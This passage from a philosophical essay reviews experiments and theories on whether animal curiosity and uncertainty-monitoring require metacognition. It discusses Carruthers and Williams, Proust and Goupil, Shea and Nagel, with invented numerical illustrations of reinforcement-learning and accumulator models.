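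Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, showed that a simple reinforcement learner does the same. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a correct answer is worth 1, the time-out after a wrong answer −1, and moving on 0.2, since the next trial may bring food. If "dense" is right 95% of the time for a very dense pattern, that answer is worth an average of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If it is right 55% of the time for a pattern close to the boundary, it is worth 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. A learner that compares these values with the 0.2 for moving on will answer the first and decline the second. Updates like Q-learning's move each value towards its average reward, so the learner does not have to record how accurate it is.

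Couchman, Coutinho, Beran and Smith (2010) had tried to rule out this kind of explanation. They gave monkeys feedback on the hardest patterns only after a block of trials, so that a monkey could not link a pattern to a time-out. The monkeys still declined those patterns, but Le Pelley's model reproduced this behaviour too. A learner that treats similar patterns alike can apply what it learned from easier patterns to harder ones. Answering "dense" has brought food for patterns on one side of the boundary and time-outs for patterns on the other, and near the boundary the two effects largely cancel out.

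Like Le Pelley, Carruthers and Williams give a first-order explanation, which doesn't require the animal to represent its own uncertainty. But they think monkeys make flexible decisions, and reject the idea that habit alone explains the behaviour. On their account, a monkey facing a difficult pattern imagines answering, expects a boring time-out, and finds the third symbol more attractive. The monkey is anticipating what its answer will lead to, whereas Le Pelley's learner only looks up what that answer has been worth in the past.

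Their account did make a successful prediction about capuchins. Capuchins at first did not use the third symbol the way macaques do, and some researchers took this as evidence that macaques have metacognition and capuchins don't. Carruthers and Ritchie suggested in 2012 that capuchins might just care less about risk. Beran, Perdue, Church and Smith (2016) then gave capuchins six possible answers instead of two, which lowered the chance of guessing correctly from 50% to under 20%, and the capuchins began to decline difficult trials.

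The invented payoffs reproduce this too. Suppose a time-out matters much less to a capuchin and is worth only −0.2:

| Average value of guessing | Time-out worth −1 | Time-out worth −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two possible answers | 0 | 0.40 |
| Six possible answers | −0.67 | 0 |

Declining is still worth 0.2. An animal that dislikes the time-out as much as it likes the food should decline whether there are two answers or six, as a macaque might. One that hardly minds the time-out should guess when there are two answers and decline when there are six. On this account, the species differ in how much they dislike a penalty, which is little evidence about their awareness of uncertainty.

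Memory tests are harder for Le Pelley's explanation to account for. When monkeys could decline a memory test, its difficulty depended on whether the monkey still remembered the picture, not on how the picture looked. A learner that attached values only to what was on the screen could not tell a remembered picture from a forgotten one. It could succeed if the presence or absence of a memory counted as part of its situation, but then its choices would depend on something inside it. Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007) also found that monkeys that had learned to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks went on to bet sensibly in a memory task. Values attached to line lengths or dot patterns would not have helped them bet on remembered pictures.

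Carruthers and Williams reply, as they do about the bird that cannot remember where it stored food, that having or lacking a memory just means acting differently in the two cases. This may explain why a monkey takes or declines a single kind of test. It explains less well why a habit of betting carried over to a new task, which suggests that the monkeys had learned about something the tasks had in common. That could be an expectation of success, which need not be about the monkey's mind, or a signal of uncertainty.

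People who do the same tasks say they decline trials because they are unsure. Carruthers and Williams accept that uncertainty caused the choice, but not that awareness of the uncertainty caused it. They argue that people are often wrong about why they act as they do, and that someone explaining why she skipped a hard trial will naturally mention her uncertainty whether or not she was thinking about it at the time.

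### Confidence after a choice

Some experiments measure what animals do after they answer and before they learn whether they were right. Beran and colleagues (2015) gave chimpanzees a memory task in which a correct choice briefly made food available at a hopper some way from the screen. The chimpanzees set off for the hopper after correct answers and tended not to after wrong ones. On Carruthers and Williams's view, a judgment about the screen, such as *the picture I touched was there before*, would also be enough to explain this behavior.

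How long a rat will wait for a reward gives a finer measure. In one kind of experiment, a rat decides which of two odours is stronger in a mixture and then waits for a drink that arrives after an unpredictable delay, if at all. Rats wait longest after correct choices on easy mixtures and give up soonest after wrong choices on the same mixtures, with hard mixtures in between. The mixture alone cannot explain this, because rats wait for different times after the same mixture. But a mixture can smell different to a rat from trial to trial, and a rat gets an easy one wrong only when it smells different from usual. The rat could therefore base its waiting on how the mixture smelled on that trial.

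Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) temporarily switched off part of the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain. The rats chose as accurately as before, but the time they waited no longer matched how likely they were to be right. So the process that guides waiting is partly separate from the one that guides choice. This is a problem for any account on which confident behaviour is simply the normal effect of a good memory or perception, because the rats' confident behaviour was disrupted even though their perception was intact. The experiment doesn't settle whether the separate process represents the rat's accuracy or just the chance of a drink.

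### Do the animal tasks use human metacognition?

If declining a hard trial requires metacognition, people who are good at judging their own confidence should also be good at declining the right trials. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues tested this in a 2019 study, which Carruthers and Williams, two of its co-authors, summarise. Autistic and non-autistic adults did two tasks that used the same kind of material. The "implicit" task was modelled on the monkey experiments, and in the "explicit" task participants said how sure they were of their answers. The researchers also measured mindreading, the ability to work out what others think and feel, which many autistic people find difficult.

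Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated in both groups. The autistic adults did as well as the others at declining trials, but were less accurate when reporting their confidence. Mindreading ability partly predicted performance on the explicit task but not on the implicit one.

*Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (2021) tested the idea in three further experiments. In the first, autistic children and adolescents showed the same pattern as the adults, with lower accuracy only on the explicit task. In the second, non-autistic adults did the tasks while also doing another that required mindreading. This made their confidence reports less accurate but did not affect how well they declined trials. The third experiment added other secondary tasks, and the results indicated that mindreading itself interfered with the reports, not just the effort of doing two things at once.

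Carruthers and Williams had predicted this division. They think explicit metacognition is mindreading turned on oneself, and that it plays no part when a monkey declines a trial. They also argue that if monkeys already had the ability, natural selection should have strongly favored improving it in human ancestors, who depended heavily on learning from one another. Yet people are generally weakly accurate at best about their own cognition, and they improve slowly, with instruction. A critic could reply that people also learn arithmetic slowly and with instruction, even though many animals have an inborn sense of number. Carruthers and Williams answer that exact arithmetic is only a few thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have improved it much, whereas people have always depended on learning.

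There is good evidence that the animal tasks do not use whatever people use to report their confidence. The same evidence gives weaker support to the claim that the tasks involve no metacognition at all, because implicit and explicit metacognition could be separate abilities. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge this possibility but see little reason to believe it, and they point out that it would mean giving up the idea that monkeys have taken a first step towards human self-awareness. But the view that animals have only a simple signal of uncertainty does not depend on that idea. Such a signal might guide whether a person declines a trial and still contribute very little to what she says about her confidence, if her report depends mostly on her beliefs about the task and her own abilities.

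These experiments also studied declining trials rather than searching for information. Carruthers and Williams proposed a similar test for search, in which people would look for information they needed while also judging their confidence in something else. If search required thinking about one's own knowledge, the second task should interfere with it. This test would bear more directly on curiosity than the monkeys' use of the third symbol.

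### What behaviour alone can establish

Behaviour can show what information an animal is using. The apes at the tubes and the toddlers who asked for help acted differently depending on what they knew, and good controls make it unlikely that they were just responding to a screen, a delay or a habit. The kea gave no such evidence. Behaviour can also distinguish between some first-order explanations. The chimpanzees that looked before naming their food were not simply searching for something to eat, and a learner that has only the information on the screen cannot pass the memory test.

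It is hard to tell from behaviour whether an animal is using information about its own mind or about the world. An ape that thinks "I probably don't remember which tube it was" and one that thinks "the food is probably not in that tube" should look under the same conditions, provided the two estimates rise and fall together. Making the food better or the looking harder doesn't help, because both apes should adjust in the same way. A useful experiment would have to separate the two estimates, as switching off the rats' orbitofrontal cortex separated choosing from waiting, or test whether an animal uses one signal of uncertainty across tasks that have nothing else in common. Even then, the results would be better evidence that the animal has a signal that tracks its ignorance than that it thinks of itself as ignorant.

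How much this matters depends on how the desire-to-know view is read. The demanding reading requires a concept of knowledge, and none of these experiments gives strong evidence that animals or prelinguistic infants have one. On the undemanding reading, a creature only has to reliably detect whether it knows something and act to find out when it does not. Apes and toddlers come close to doing this, whether or not Carruthers and Williams are right about what the animals represent.

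But the undemanding reading also requires the creature to want the knowledge for its own sake, and neither kind of experiment tests for both that desire and sensitivity to ignorance. The apes looked into tubes to get food, the toddlers asked for help to get a toy, and the macaques declined trials to avoid a penalty. The monkeys that gave up some reward for useless information, and the rats that preferred the changed arm, had no such practical motive, but they were not compared with animals that already had the information. The broken box experiment came closest to testing both, since the reward was the same whether or not there was something to explain, but it produced only a weak effect in children and none in kea. A stronger test would let an animal see inside one of two closed boxes, offer no reward for opening either, and record whether it opened the other one first.

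## Can a creature register its ignorance without thinking about its own mind?

An animal that opened only the box it had not yet seen inside would be responding to the difference between what it knows and what it does not. Defenders of the questioning view hold that animals can be curious without thinking about knowledge, so they need to explain how an animal could do this. If curiosity starts when an animal notices its own ignorance, the animal still has to think about knowledge, though as a cause of its curiosity rather than as part of its content.

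*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* develops this objection by comparing curiosity with other emotions, which begin with an appraisal, a quick assessment of what something means for the creature. Fear follows an appraisal of danger, and disgust follows an appraisal that something may be poisonous or contaminated. It is hard to think of any appraisal, other than one of the creature's own ignorance, that would lead to the question *what is that?* In people, curiosity and awareness of ignorance often go together, and Inan says that this awareness arouses curiosity. If that were true of every curious creature, the questioning view would require as much self-awareness as the view it was meant to replace.

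### Failing to reach a threshold

Carruthers's first answer, in *Basic Questions*, is that ignorance can cause curiosity without the creature representing that ignorance. For example, a chimpanzee looks up when the second-ranking male threatens the top male because neither of her two predictions about the fight has won out.

The explanation relies on accumulator models, which psychologists use to predict how quickly and accurately people make simple judgments. In these models, each possible answer has a group of neurons whose activity builds up as evidence for that answer comes in, and the first group to reach a threshold determines the judgment. Raising the threshold makes judgments slower but more reliable.

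Some invented numbers show how the process can stall. At each step, a group gains its evidence, loses 30% of the activity it had, and loses a further amount equal to 20% of its rival's activity. A prediction forms when a group reaches 10. When the top male threatens an adolescent, the evidence might be 4 for the top male and 1 for the adolescent, and the first group reaches 10 on the fifth step. When the two males are well matched, the evidence might be 3 for each. Both groups then climb to 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and level off just below 6. The second fight gives the chimpanzee more evidence in total, but she never gets a prediction from it. (Real models also add random fluctuations, which sometimes push one group over the threshold by luck.)

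Since all this activity is about the fight, the chimpanzee's curiosity would have a first-order cause as well as a first-order content.

But the account has a problem with timing. In the easy fight, too, neither group has reached the threshold at the fourth step, although the chimpanzee is about to have her prediction. A stalled process differs from an unfinished one only because it keeps failing to reach the threshold, so curiosity could not begin until some time limit had passed. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* points out that curiosity often begins almost immediately. The time limit would also bring back the original objection, because a mechanism that became active whenever no prediction had formed by, say, the tenth step would itself be a signal of ignorance.

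### A group of neurons for not knowing

Carruthers's second answer, in *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity*, accepts such a signal. It adds another group of neurons to the competition, and this group becomes more active the more the others fail. If it reaches the threshold first, the creature becomes curious. (Other writers cite the paper under different years because the journal accepted it in 2021 and printed it in 2024, according to Carruthers's publication list, *All (most) articles, arranged chronologically*.)

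The model for this is a task in which people see a string of letters and decide as fast as they can whether it is a word. Readers would be slow to reject "blint" if they had to wait for every word they know to fail to match. Researchers have successfully modelled people's performance with a separate accumulator for "not a word", which gathers evidence as recognition fails. The task closely resembles deciding whether one knows what something is, so it shows that a brain could quickly detect its own failures of recognition. This is only indirect evidence about cats, though, because the readers are told to report when a string is not a word.

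This extra group, which represents *not known*, makes the cat investigate the unfamiliar mechanical toy. In the passage that Nagel quotes from Carruthers, the process starts with a prediction error, when the toy's noise draws the cat's attention and the cat fails to recognise it. The *not known* signal then normally lasts until the cat has an answer or something more important comes up.

The rule from the chimpanzee's fight can be extended to this case. Suppose the *not known* group receives 5 minus the lead of the best match over the next best, and that each group now loses 20% of the activity of every rival. With only two familiar candidates, the results are:

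| | A real mouse | The unfamiliar toy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for *mouse* | 5 | 2 |
| Evidence for *ball* | 1 | 2 |
| Input to *not known* | 1 | 5 |
| First group to reach 10 | *Mouse*, on step 3 | *Not known*, on step 4 |
| Result without the *not known* group | *Mouse*, on step 3 | *Mouse* and *ball* both level off near 4 |

The cat becomes curious one step after it would have recognised a mouse, and the rule needs no time limit. The same rule works for the fight between well-matched males, where *not known* reaches 10 on the fifth step.

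Carruthers had another reason to add signals of this kind. Animals learn new ways of getting food because eating is rewarding when they are hungry. If they also learn new ways of satisfying curiosity, something has to reward them when they find an answer. A rat that explores its fresh bedding finds only shredded paper, so the reward can't come from what it finds. As Nagel reports, Carruthers therefore added a second signal with the content *learning is happening*. In his earlier version, curious behaviour tended to result in learning, but nothing in the animal registered it.

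### Metacognition without a model of minds

Carruthers accepts that the *not known* signal is metacognitive, because it is about the cat's own cognitive state. He considers it innocently so, in the phrase of *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, because all it can do is make the cat investigate. A person who thinks "I don't know what that is" can use the thought to infer that her brother might know, that she would know if she had read the label, or that she ought to keep quiet about it. These inferences depend on a model of minds, a set of ideas about how knowledge relates to seeing, asking and forgetting. The cat's signal is not connected to any such model.

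Carruthers calls this model-free metacognition, and he and Williams have defended two examples of it. The first is the *not known* signal, which they find in curiosity and also in failed searches of memory. This is a change from 2019, when they thought that the hungry bird that cannot remember where it stored its food simply lacked the memory, with nothing in it to register the lack. The second example is mental effort. Many animals decide how hard to concentrate, and Carruthers and Williams think that they do so by weighing a graded signal of how heavily they are using their attention and working memory. Such a signal would be about a mental process, but an animal could use it with no idea of what attention is.

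In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a "model-free" agent lacks a model of its environment. The two senses are easy to confuse, and Nagel herself explains Carruthers's phrase with the contrast between habitual and strategic cognition, which belongs to reinforcement learning. But a creature can be model-free in one sense and not the other. A rat that plans a route on a mental map is a model-based learner, but if an ignorance signal makes it stop and sniff at something on the way, its metacognition is model-free. So researchers who call a learning program model-free have not said whether it has metacognition of either kind.

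### Curiosity as a feeling

In *Curiosity as a metacognitive feeling*, Proust and Goupil (2023) go further and treat metacognition as part of curiosity. Goupil led the experiment in which toddlers asked for help when they had forgotten where a toy was. In a talk with the same title, Goupil (2025) describes two steps of monitoring that together trigger curiosity. The creature evaluates its own need for information, and it predicts how likely it is to gain a significant amount by exploring its surroundings. The resulting feeling guides what it does next.

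The second step deals with a problem for any theory based on ignorance alone. An animal whose curiosity depended only on failed predictions would watch television static indefinitely, as some learning agents can. If the animal also estimates how much it can learn, it should soon lose interest. Carruthers could explain the loss of interest by the absence of a reward signal for learning. The two explanations make different predictions about an animal that has seen static before. If it can recognise from the start that there is nothing to learn, it should ignore a new screen of static without watching it first.

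The broader theory is Proust's account of procedural metacognition, defined in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019) as monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive activity without representing it conceptually. For example, someone trying to recall an actor's name may feel that the name is about to come to her. According to research by the psychologist Asher Koriat, such feelings come from cues in the search rather than from inspecting the memory. These cues include how soon anything comes to mind, how long the search takes and how many alternatives it brings up. They work unconsciously, but the feeling they produce is conscious, and the person can use it to decide whether to keep trying.

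Proust thinks creatures learn by reinforcement to rely on the right cues. This differs from learning which actions bring food, because the feedback comes from the creature's own activity. If quick answers have usually been correct, quickness comes to produce confidence. If quick answers then start to be wrong, the mismatch between expected and actual success lowers the confidence that quickness produces.

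Children seem to have such feelings before they can report them. Proust describes a study in which three-and-a-half-year-olds learned which object went with which animal, tried to pick the right object out of four, and then rated their confidence on a scale of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they had remembered than for pairs they had not. But they looked longer at the most confident faces after correct answers, so they were sensitive to their own accuracy even though their ratings did not reflect it.

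Proust also describes an experiment by Goupil and Kouider (2016) in which infants of 12 and 18 months pointed to the box where they thought a toy was, then searched in it. The toy was out of reach in a hidden pocket, so the researchers could measure how long each infant kept searching. Proust argues that if persistence depended only on memory strength, it should have varied only with the delay before pointing, but infants also searched longer when they had chosen the right box. However, memory strength can vary between trials with the same delay, and a stronger memory would produce both more correct choices and longer searches. The result therefore fits Proust's account but doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that persistence depends only on memory strength.

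### How much of the disagreement is about a word?

Proust and Carruthers agree that an animal can be curious without the concept of knowledge, and that its curiosity can direct its attention and search. Since Carruthers added the *not known* signal, they also agree that something in the animal responds to its lack of information. Proust suspected as early as 2019 that Carruthers's questioning attitude, once fully worked out, might be the same thing as procedural metacognition.

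Part of the remaining disagreement is verbal. Proust calls a process metacognitive if it monitors and controls cognitive activity, whereas Carruthers reserves the word for processes that represent cognitive activity, so each could deny that the other's central example is metacognitive. Proust says that feelings of uncertainty are not metarepresentations, because a metarepresentation refers to the content of another representation and feelings do not. By Carruthers's definition, then, these feelings ought not to count as metacognitive. His own *not known* signal does represent a cognitive state, but it works below the level of what the whole animal feels or decides, and Proust's definition covers only control by the whole animal.

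Proust makes this restriction in reply to Carruthers, who had objected to the broader use of the word. If monitoring and prediction were enough for metacognition, he argued, the systems that control movement, combine the senses and produce emotions would all qualify, and the notion would become trivial. Proust replies that those systems work automatically. When someone listens to a friend in a noisy room, her brain relies more on the movement of the friend's lips, and she has no choice about it. But if she feels uncertain about what she heard, she can choose to ask again or let it pass. An animal about to leap across a gap usually needs to judge whether it can make the jump, and only sometimes whether it knows enough about the gap to try.

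The reply keeps the notion from being trivial, but it relies heavily on conscious feelings, and this leads to a disagreement that isn't just about words. For Proust and Goupil, the feeling explains what a curious animal does. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* accepts their nonconceptual signals of a need for information, but sees no reason to think that feelings are the basic explanation of curious behavior. On its account, feelings help to explain how people report their curiosity, and are probably less widespread among animals than curiosity is. Proust argues that an animal has to weigh its uncertainty against effort, risk and reward, and that conscious feelings provide a common measure for all of these. She adds that monkeys and rats use brain areas similar to the human ones when they respond to their own uncertainty. A critic could accept the need for a common measure and still ask why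 it has to be conscious, since a program can compare effort, risk and reward as numbers.

They also disagree about whether the content of curiosity is a question. In a 2024 paper, Carruthers keeps the question and adds a signal that triggers it, while Goupil says that computational models and experiments fit her and Proust's account and are hard to explain with a basic attitude of questioning. Here, at least, the theories predict different behaviour. A creature that represents a question should be able to use what it learns to rule out answers, as the orangutans with the three cups may have done, but a feeling that something is worth exploring would not by itself make this possible.

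### Prediction errors as representations of representations

If a single group of neurons can represent a creature's ignorance, even simpler signals might represent its mental states. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that reward prediction errors do. An animal or a program uses these signals to correct its expectation of reward. The bracketed term in the Q-learning formula is one example.

Suppose a monkey expects two drops of juice after a light comes on and gets five. The error is +3, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the monkey's expectation rises to 3.5. Shea's argument can be put in four steps:

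1. The expectation is a representation, because it can be right or wrong about how much juice follows the light.
2. The error signal depends on how far the expectation is from what arrives. Five drops produce an error of +3 in a monkey that expected two, and of 0 in a monkey that expected five.
3. The function of the signal is to correct the expectation, and it does this well only if it matches that difference.
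4. So the signal represents the expectation as having been three drops too low, and a representation of how accurate another representation is counts as a metarepresentation.

The monkey doesn't need a concept of expectation for this. The metarepresentation would be nonconceptual, consisting of more or less activity in certain neurons. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* also describes the signal as indicating that an estimate of reward was inaccurate.

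Carruthers criticises Shea's proposal and considers mental effort a more plausible example of nonconceptual metacognition. His complaint about triviality applies to the proposal, because brains seem to use prediction errors nearly everywhere, including in moving a hand. But a process could be common and still be metarepresentational, so the complaint does not show that Shea is wrong.

A more direct criticism is that the signal might be about the juice. One first-order reading is *three drops more than usual*. This fails when the monkey's expectation is mistaken. If five drops are usual but the monkey expects two, receiving five still produces an error of +3, which correctly raises the expectation even though the reading is false. Another reading is *three drops more than that*, where the expectation supplies the amount for comparison. This is true whenever the signal is accurate, and it refers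 only to juice. Similarly, a tailor who finds that a sleeve is three centimetres longer than his pattern is comparing lengths, and need not be thinking about the pattern as a representation. Shea can answer that the signal is used to change the expectation, not the juice. The main dispute is whether that use is enough to make the signal *about* the expectation.

Even if Shea is right, a reward prediction error does not represent ignorance. It measures one mistake about one quantity on one occasion. A Q-learner in an unexplored maze with no reward so far is ignorant of nearly everything, but all its prediction errors are zero. If a lever gives a reward at random half the time, an animal that has learned the odds perfectly will still have a prediction error on every pull.

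### When a signal represents ignorance

Plenty of things inside an animal vary with how much it knows. Its heart may beat faster near unfamiliar objects, but that does not make its heartbeat a representation of its ignorance. Carruthers's reason for treating the *not known* signal differently is that the information it carries helps to explain why the animal has it. The information keeps the behaviour going and makes it adaptive. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* expresses the same idea by saying that the signal carries information about ignorance as part of its "sustaining function". This gives a test with three conditions:

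- **Tracking:** the signal is stronger when the creature fails to recognise or predict something than when it succeeds, even if the thing itself is the same.
- **Use:** the signal makes the creature act in ways that tend to end its ignorance.
- **Explanation:** the creature has the signal, or goes on responding to it, because the signal is active when the creature is ignorant and investigating is therefore worthwhile.

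Suppose a mouse sniffs more whenever it is dark. Darkness usually goes with not knowing what is nearby, so the sniffing and the signal behind it correlate with ignorance. But the signal would also be strong in the mouse's own dark nest, which it knows well, and weak beside a strange object in daylight, so it fails the tracking condition. The heartbeat might pass that condition but fail the others, if it speeds up to prepare the animal to run. The chimpanzee's stalled predictions don't qualify either, because on Carruthers's first account there is no separate signal to track ignorance.

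If Carruthers's hypothesis is correct, the cat's signal meets the conditions. The signal should be weaker in a cat that has played with the toy for a week than in a cat seeing the same toy for the first time. It makes the second cat investigate, and it presumably evolved because investigating unfamiliar things is useful. An experimenter could test the last condition more directly in an animal that has learned to respond to a signal. If investigating no longer led to any learning, the animal should gradually stop responding, even if nothing else about the situation changed.

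The objection to Shea raises a similar doubt about the cat, whose signal may represent only that the toy is unlike a mouse or a ball. But a broom is also unlike both, and a cat that knows brooms should have no ignorance signal when it sees one. The signal depends on whether anything in the cat's memory fits. A defender of the first-order reading could still say that the signal represents the toy as new, and that newness is a property of the toy. But the same toy can be new to one cat and familiar to another, so its newness has to depend on the cat's ability to recognise it.

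It is less clear that the signal's content is *not known* rather than just *undecided*. Suppose the toy looks so much like a mouse that the mouse group quickly wins. The cat doesn't know what the toy is, but the signal stays weak. In Carruthers's account, the cat's failure to settle on an answer activates the signal, and a wrong answer turns it off as effectively as a right one. Nagel's objection that curiosity should aim at knowledge and not just belief therefore applies to the signal too. Carruthers could reply that the cat detects its ignorance by failing to settle, and that a detector can miss some cases. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, and many philosophers think the frog's signal still represents food, because the purpose of snapping is to catch food. Whether the cat's signal represents ignorance or indecision then depends on which of them explains why cats have it. Ending indecision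 would be of little use to a cat if its answers were usually wrong, which favours ignorance.

A signal can meet all three conditions without the creature being aware of anything. The creature also doesn't have to represent the ignorance as its own, or use the signal for anything besides investigating.

### Curiosity without a failed recognition

Nagel objects mainly to the claim that curiosity is a reaction to something the animal fails to recognise. Her clearest counterexample is a sealed envelope that someone has promised not to open. After three days on the hall table, it looks the same as when it arrived. The person recognises it every time she passes, and nothing about it surprises her, yet she may be more curious than ever.

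Carruthers could say that the signal concerns the contents of the envelope. She has several guesses about the letter, none strong enough to win, just as neither of the chimpanzee's predictions could. This reply is reasonable, but it requires giving up the claim that a prediction error nearly always starts curiosity. It also doesn't explain why her curiosity grows, since she is no more ignorant on the third day than on the first. Something other than the signal's strength must be changing, perhaps how often she thinks about the letter or how much it matters to her.

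An experiment by Hsee and Ruan raises a similar problem in a more controlled setting. They left people waiting in a room with 30 trick pens. Ten had red stickers and always gave a mild electric shock when clicked, ten had green stickers and never did, and ten had yellow stickers and might do either. In four minutes, people clicked an average of 4.16 yellow pens, 1.69 green ones and 1.03 red ones. In a lecture handout, *Knowledge and surprise*, Nagel (2023) uses the pens to argue that prediction error does not fit many cases of curiosity. Everyone recognised the pens, and any surprise came after the click. An ignorance signal could still have been active before the click, since *shock* and *no shock* would be evenly matched for a yellow pen. But then the signal should be just as active before every coin toss, and people do not sit tossing coins to see how they land.

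Carruthers has an answer to the coins, because he holds that the signal leads to curiosity only if the creature appraises its ignorance as relevant. In one of his examples, a visitor to a park notices something moving in a tree and fails to recognise it. She goes closer because she likes wildlife, whereas someone without that interest would walk on. He thinks the main difference between curiosity and a practical search is that curiosity depends on long-standing interests and values, while a practical search depends on current goals.

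Nagel asks whether the person clicking yellow pens is supposed to be "something of a pen-fancier". One can reply that everyone has an interest in electric shocks. But Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys a puzzle with six catches, clasps and levers, and their interest is harder to name. They worked at it until they could open it reliably, although they could see from the start that it contained no food. If they were just interested in how things open, the appeal to relevance comes close to restating that they were curious. Nagel suspects that a manageable opportunity to learn attracts both the monkeys and the people with the pens, whatever the topic. The second step in Goupil and Proust's account, predicting how much there is to gain, could accommodate this more easily than a list of interests.

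She also doubts that Carruthers can explain new kinds of investigation. On his account, curiosity activates behaviour that is innate or that has worked before. But octopuses tow plastic toys across the surface of the water, and when researchers gave rubber tubing to zoo animals, the anteaters put their tongues into it. The anteaters pose little difficulty for Carruthers, because their tongues are for probing holes and only the tube was new. The octopuses are a better example, although an animal with only general urges to touch and pull could start towing by accident and repeat it because it learned something.

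Animals that seek out the unfamiliar are the most serious problem for Carruthers's account. Rats will cross a painfully electrified floor to explore a new area, even when they are neither hungry nor thirsty. Rats that have gone a day without food will search through fresh bedding before eating food that is freely available. The bedding case may fit the account, because the smell of new bedding could set off an ignorance signal. But a rat that has not yet crossed the electrified floor has not encountered what is on the other side. If curiosity were only a drive to end the unsettled state that unfamiliar things produce, the rat could avoid that state by staying where it was.

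Carruthers's second signal gives the rat a reason to cross. If learning is rewarding, a rat that has enjoyed exploring before can expect to enjoy it again, and the expected reward may outweigh the shocks. The *not known* signal cannot explain the crossing on its own. It can distinguish the rat from one that already knows the area, and can direct its sniffing once it arrives, but explaining why the rat set out also requires that it found exploring attractive in advance.

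## Could curiosity need neither a thought about knowledge nor a question?

A rat that already finds exploring attractive, and has an ignorance signal to direct its sniffing, seems to have all it needs to investigate a new area, so a question would add little. Carruthers eventually drew this conclusion about his own theory. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, which *Mind & Language* published online in February 2026 and MetaTOC lists with him as sole author, objects to the questioning view he had defended since 2018. Nagel also holds that curiosity needs no question, but she still takes it to involve wanting knowledge, which she thinks animals can do without being able to think about knowledge.

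### The motoric theory, step by step

Carruthers models curiosity on other emotions. A hiker who recognises a bear as dangerous has an urge to run before she has decided anything, and has to resist it if she wants to stand still. Carruthers writes in *Which actions?* that turning to run from a sudden threat can be a direct product of fear, even though it looks like a means to an end.

Such urges can be quite abstract. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* describes an experiment by Krieglmeyer and colleagues (2010) in which people pressed keys to move a figure up or down a screen, depending on whether the word in the middle was a noun or an adjective. The word's meaning was irrelevant to the task, but people were still faster to move the figure towards pleasant words and away from unpleasant ones, whether that meant going up or down. The automatic command seems to have been something like "get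 closer to that thing", which a key press could carry out as well as a step forward.

On the motoric theory, curiosity works in the same way. For the cat with the unfamiliar mechanical toy, the steps are:

1. The cat fails to recognise the toy, and its ignorance signal becomes active.
2. The signal automatically activates urges to attend, approach, sniff and pat. Which urges arise depends on the kind of ignorance and on what the surroundings allow. The cat will act on them unless something holds them back.
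3. The cat's brain forecasts what these actions will look and feel like, as brains do for movements in general (even dragonflies seem to use such forecasts). It evaluates each forecast for effort and expected reward. Attending and sniffing may have a positive value from birth, which experience then raises or lowers.
4. This value competes with others, such as the cat's fear of the toy, and the cat investigates if the attraction is stronger.
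5. The cat learns something, and learning is rewarding. The reward depends on how much the cat learns and how relevant it is. Actions that led to it become more attractive in future, and the signal and the urges weaken as the toy becomes familiar.

Carruthers argues that the cat can find *attending* attractive, as the third step requires, without thinking about its own mind. He says the value attaches to the urge that moves the cat's attention, just as it can attach to the urge that moves a paw, and that this doesn't require the cat to represent attention as such. None of the five steps requires a concept, so he sees no reason in principle why insects couldn't be curious.

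Most of these components come from established research on movement and emotion, and all of them are compatible with the questioning view. Carruthers's case is therefore largely that his theory explains the same behaviour with one fewer representation. He cites no experiment that follows the whole sequence in a curious animal.

### What would an implicit question add?

Someone could accept the five steps and still say that the cat is implicitly asking a question. Carruthers allows this way of speaking, but he thinks such questions add nothing to the explanation. A lost animal that searches in widening circles could be said to ask implicitly *what is around here*, and one that sniffs at a strange object could be said to ask *what that is*.

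He contrasts them with cases where something implicit does help explain what happens. People who learn that John sees what is in a box conclude at once that he knows what is in it. They don't need to consult the general principle that seeing leads to knowing, because the principle is built into the way they move from one thought to the other. We still have to mention the principle to explain why they draw that conclusion. He says that attributing an implicit question to the exploring animal is a "mere gloss", because the explanation is already complete without it: exploring seems attractive, learning is rewarding, and learning reduces the urge to explore.

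But the theory may contain questions that are more than implicit. If a question is the set of its possible answers, the chimpanzee listening to the two males already has one in her head, because her ignorance signal depends on a competition between the two outcomes. Carruthers can reply that the attraction of looking up motivates her, and that the two outcomes have no further role once the signal is active. This reply works well for the cat, whose rival candidates are *mouse* and *ball*, neither of which is the answer. It works less well for the chimpanzee if she stops watching as soon as one male runs away, because she would then be using the set to tell when she has her answer, and a question would be part of what explains her behavior.

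### From sniffing to science

The theory also has to cover people who are curious about the origins of the universe. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* begins with young infants, who investigate mainly by directing their attention. They attend to most kinds of new things, but especially to faces, their native language and anything that moves by itself. Carruthers suggests that infants place a high value on agents, so they find an agent particularly attractive to watch when they don't know what it will do next. As infants gain control of their movements, they also begin to grasp things, put them in their mouths and toddle over to look at them.

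Speaking is a further addition. In his earlier account, a toddler who says "Where ball?" is expressing a questioning attitude she already has. In his new account, she has learned a routine that tends to bring the reward of learning, much as a cat might learn to lift a lid. He describes two ways she could learn it. A parent reading a story might say, "What will little-bear do? Let's turn the page and find out." The next page satisfies the child's own curiosity, so she learns that "what will" predicts this kind of reward. Or she might overhear one parent ask the other on a video call, "When will you be home?", and notice that the question got an answer.

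The second route requires the child to recognise other people's goals, and Carruthers accepts that it also requires some understanding of language and minds. The child must also learn to say "where" when she doesn't know a place and "who" when she doesn't know a person. By the time she can do this reliably, she understands questions, so it is harder to show that questions play no part in her curiosity. The theory's advantage is clearest for animals and younger infants.

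Carruthers explains scientific curiosity by the way rewards spread. If a child enjoys learning about volcanoes, looking at books about volcanoes becomes attractive, which leads to more learning and more reward. Which topics come to interest her depends on accidents such as what her family talks about and what she does well in at school. Almost any adult's interests could be explained this way afterwards, so a better test is the prediction that children who happen to learn a topic successfully should become more curious about it than equally able children who don't.

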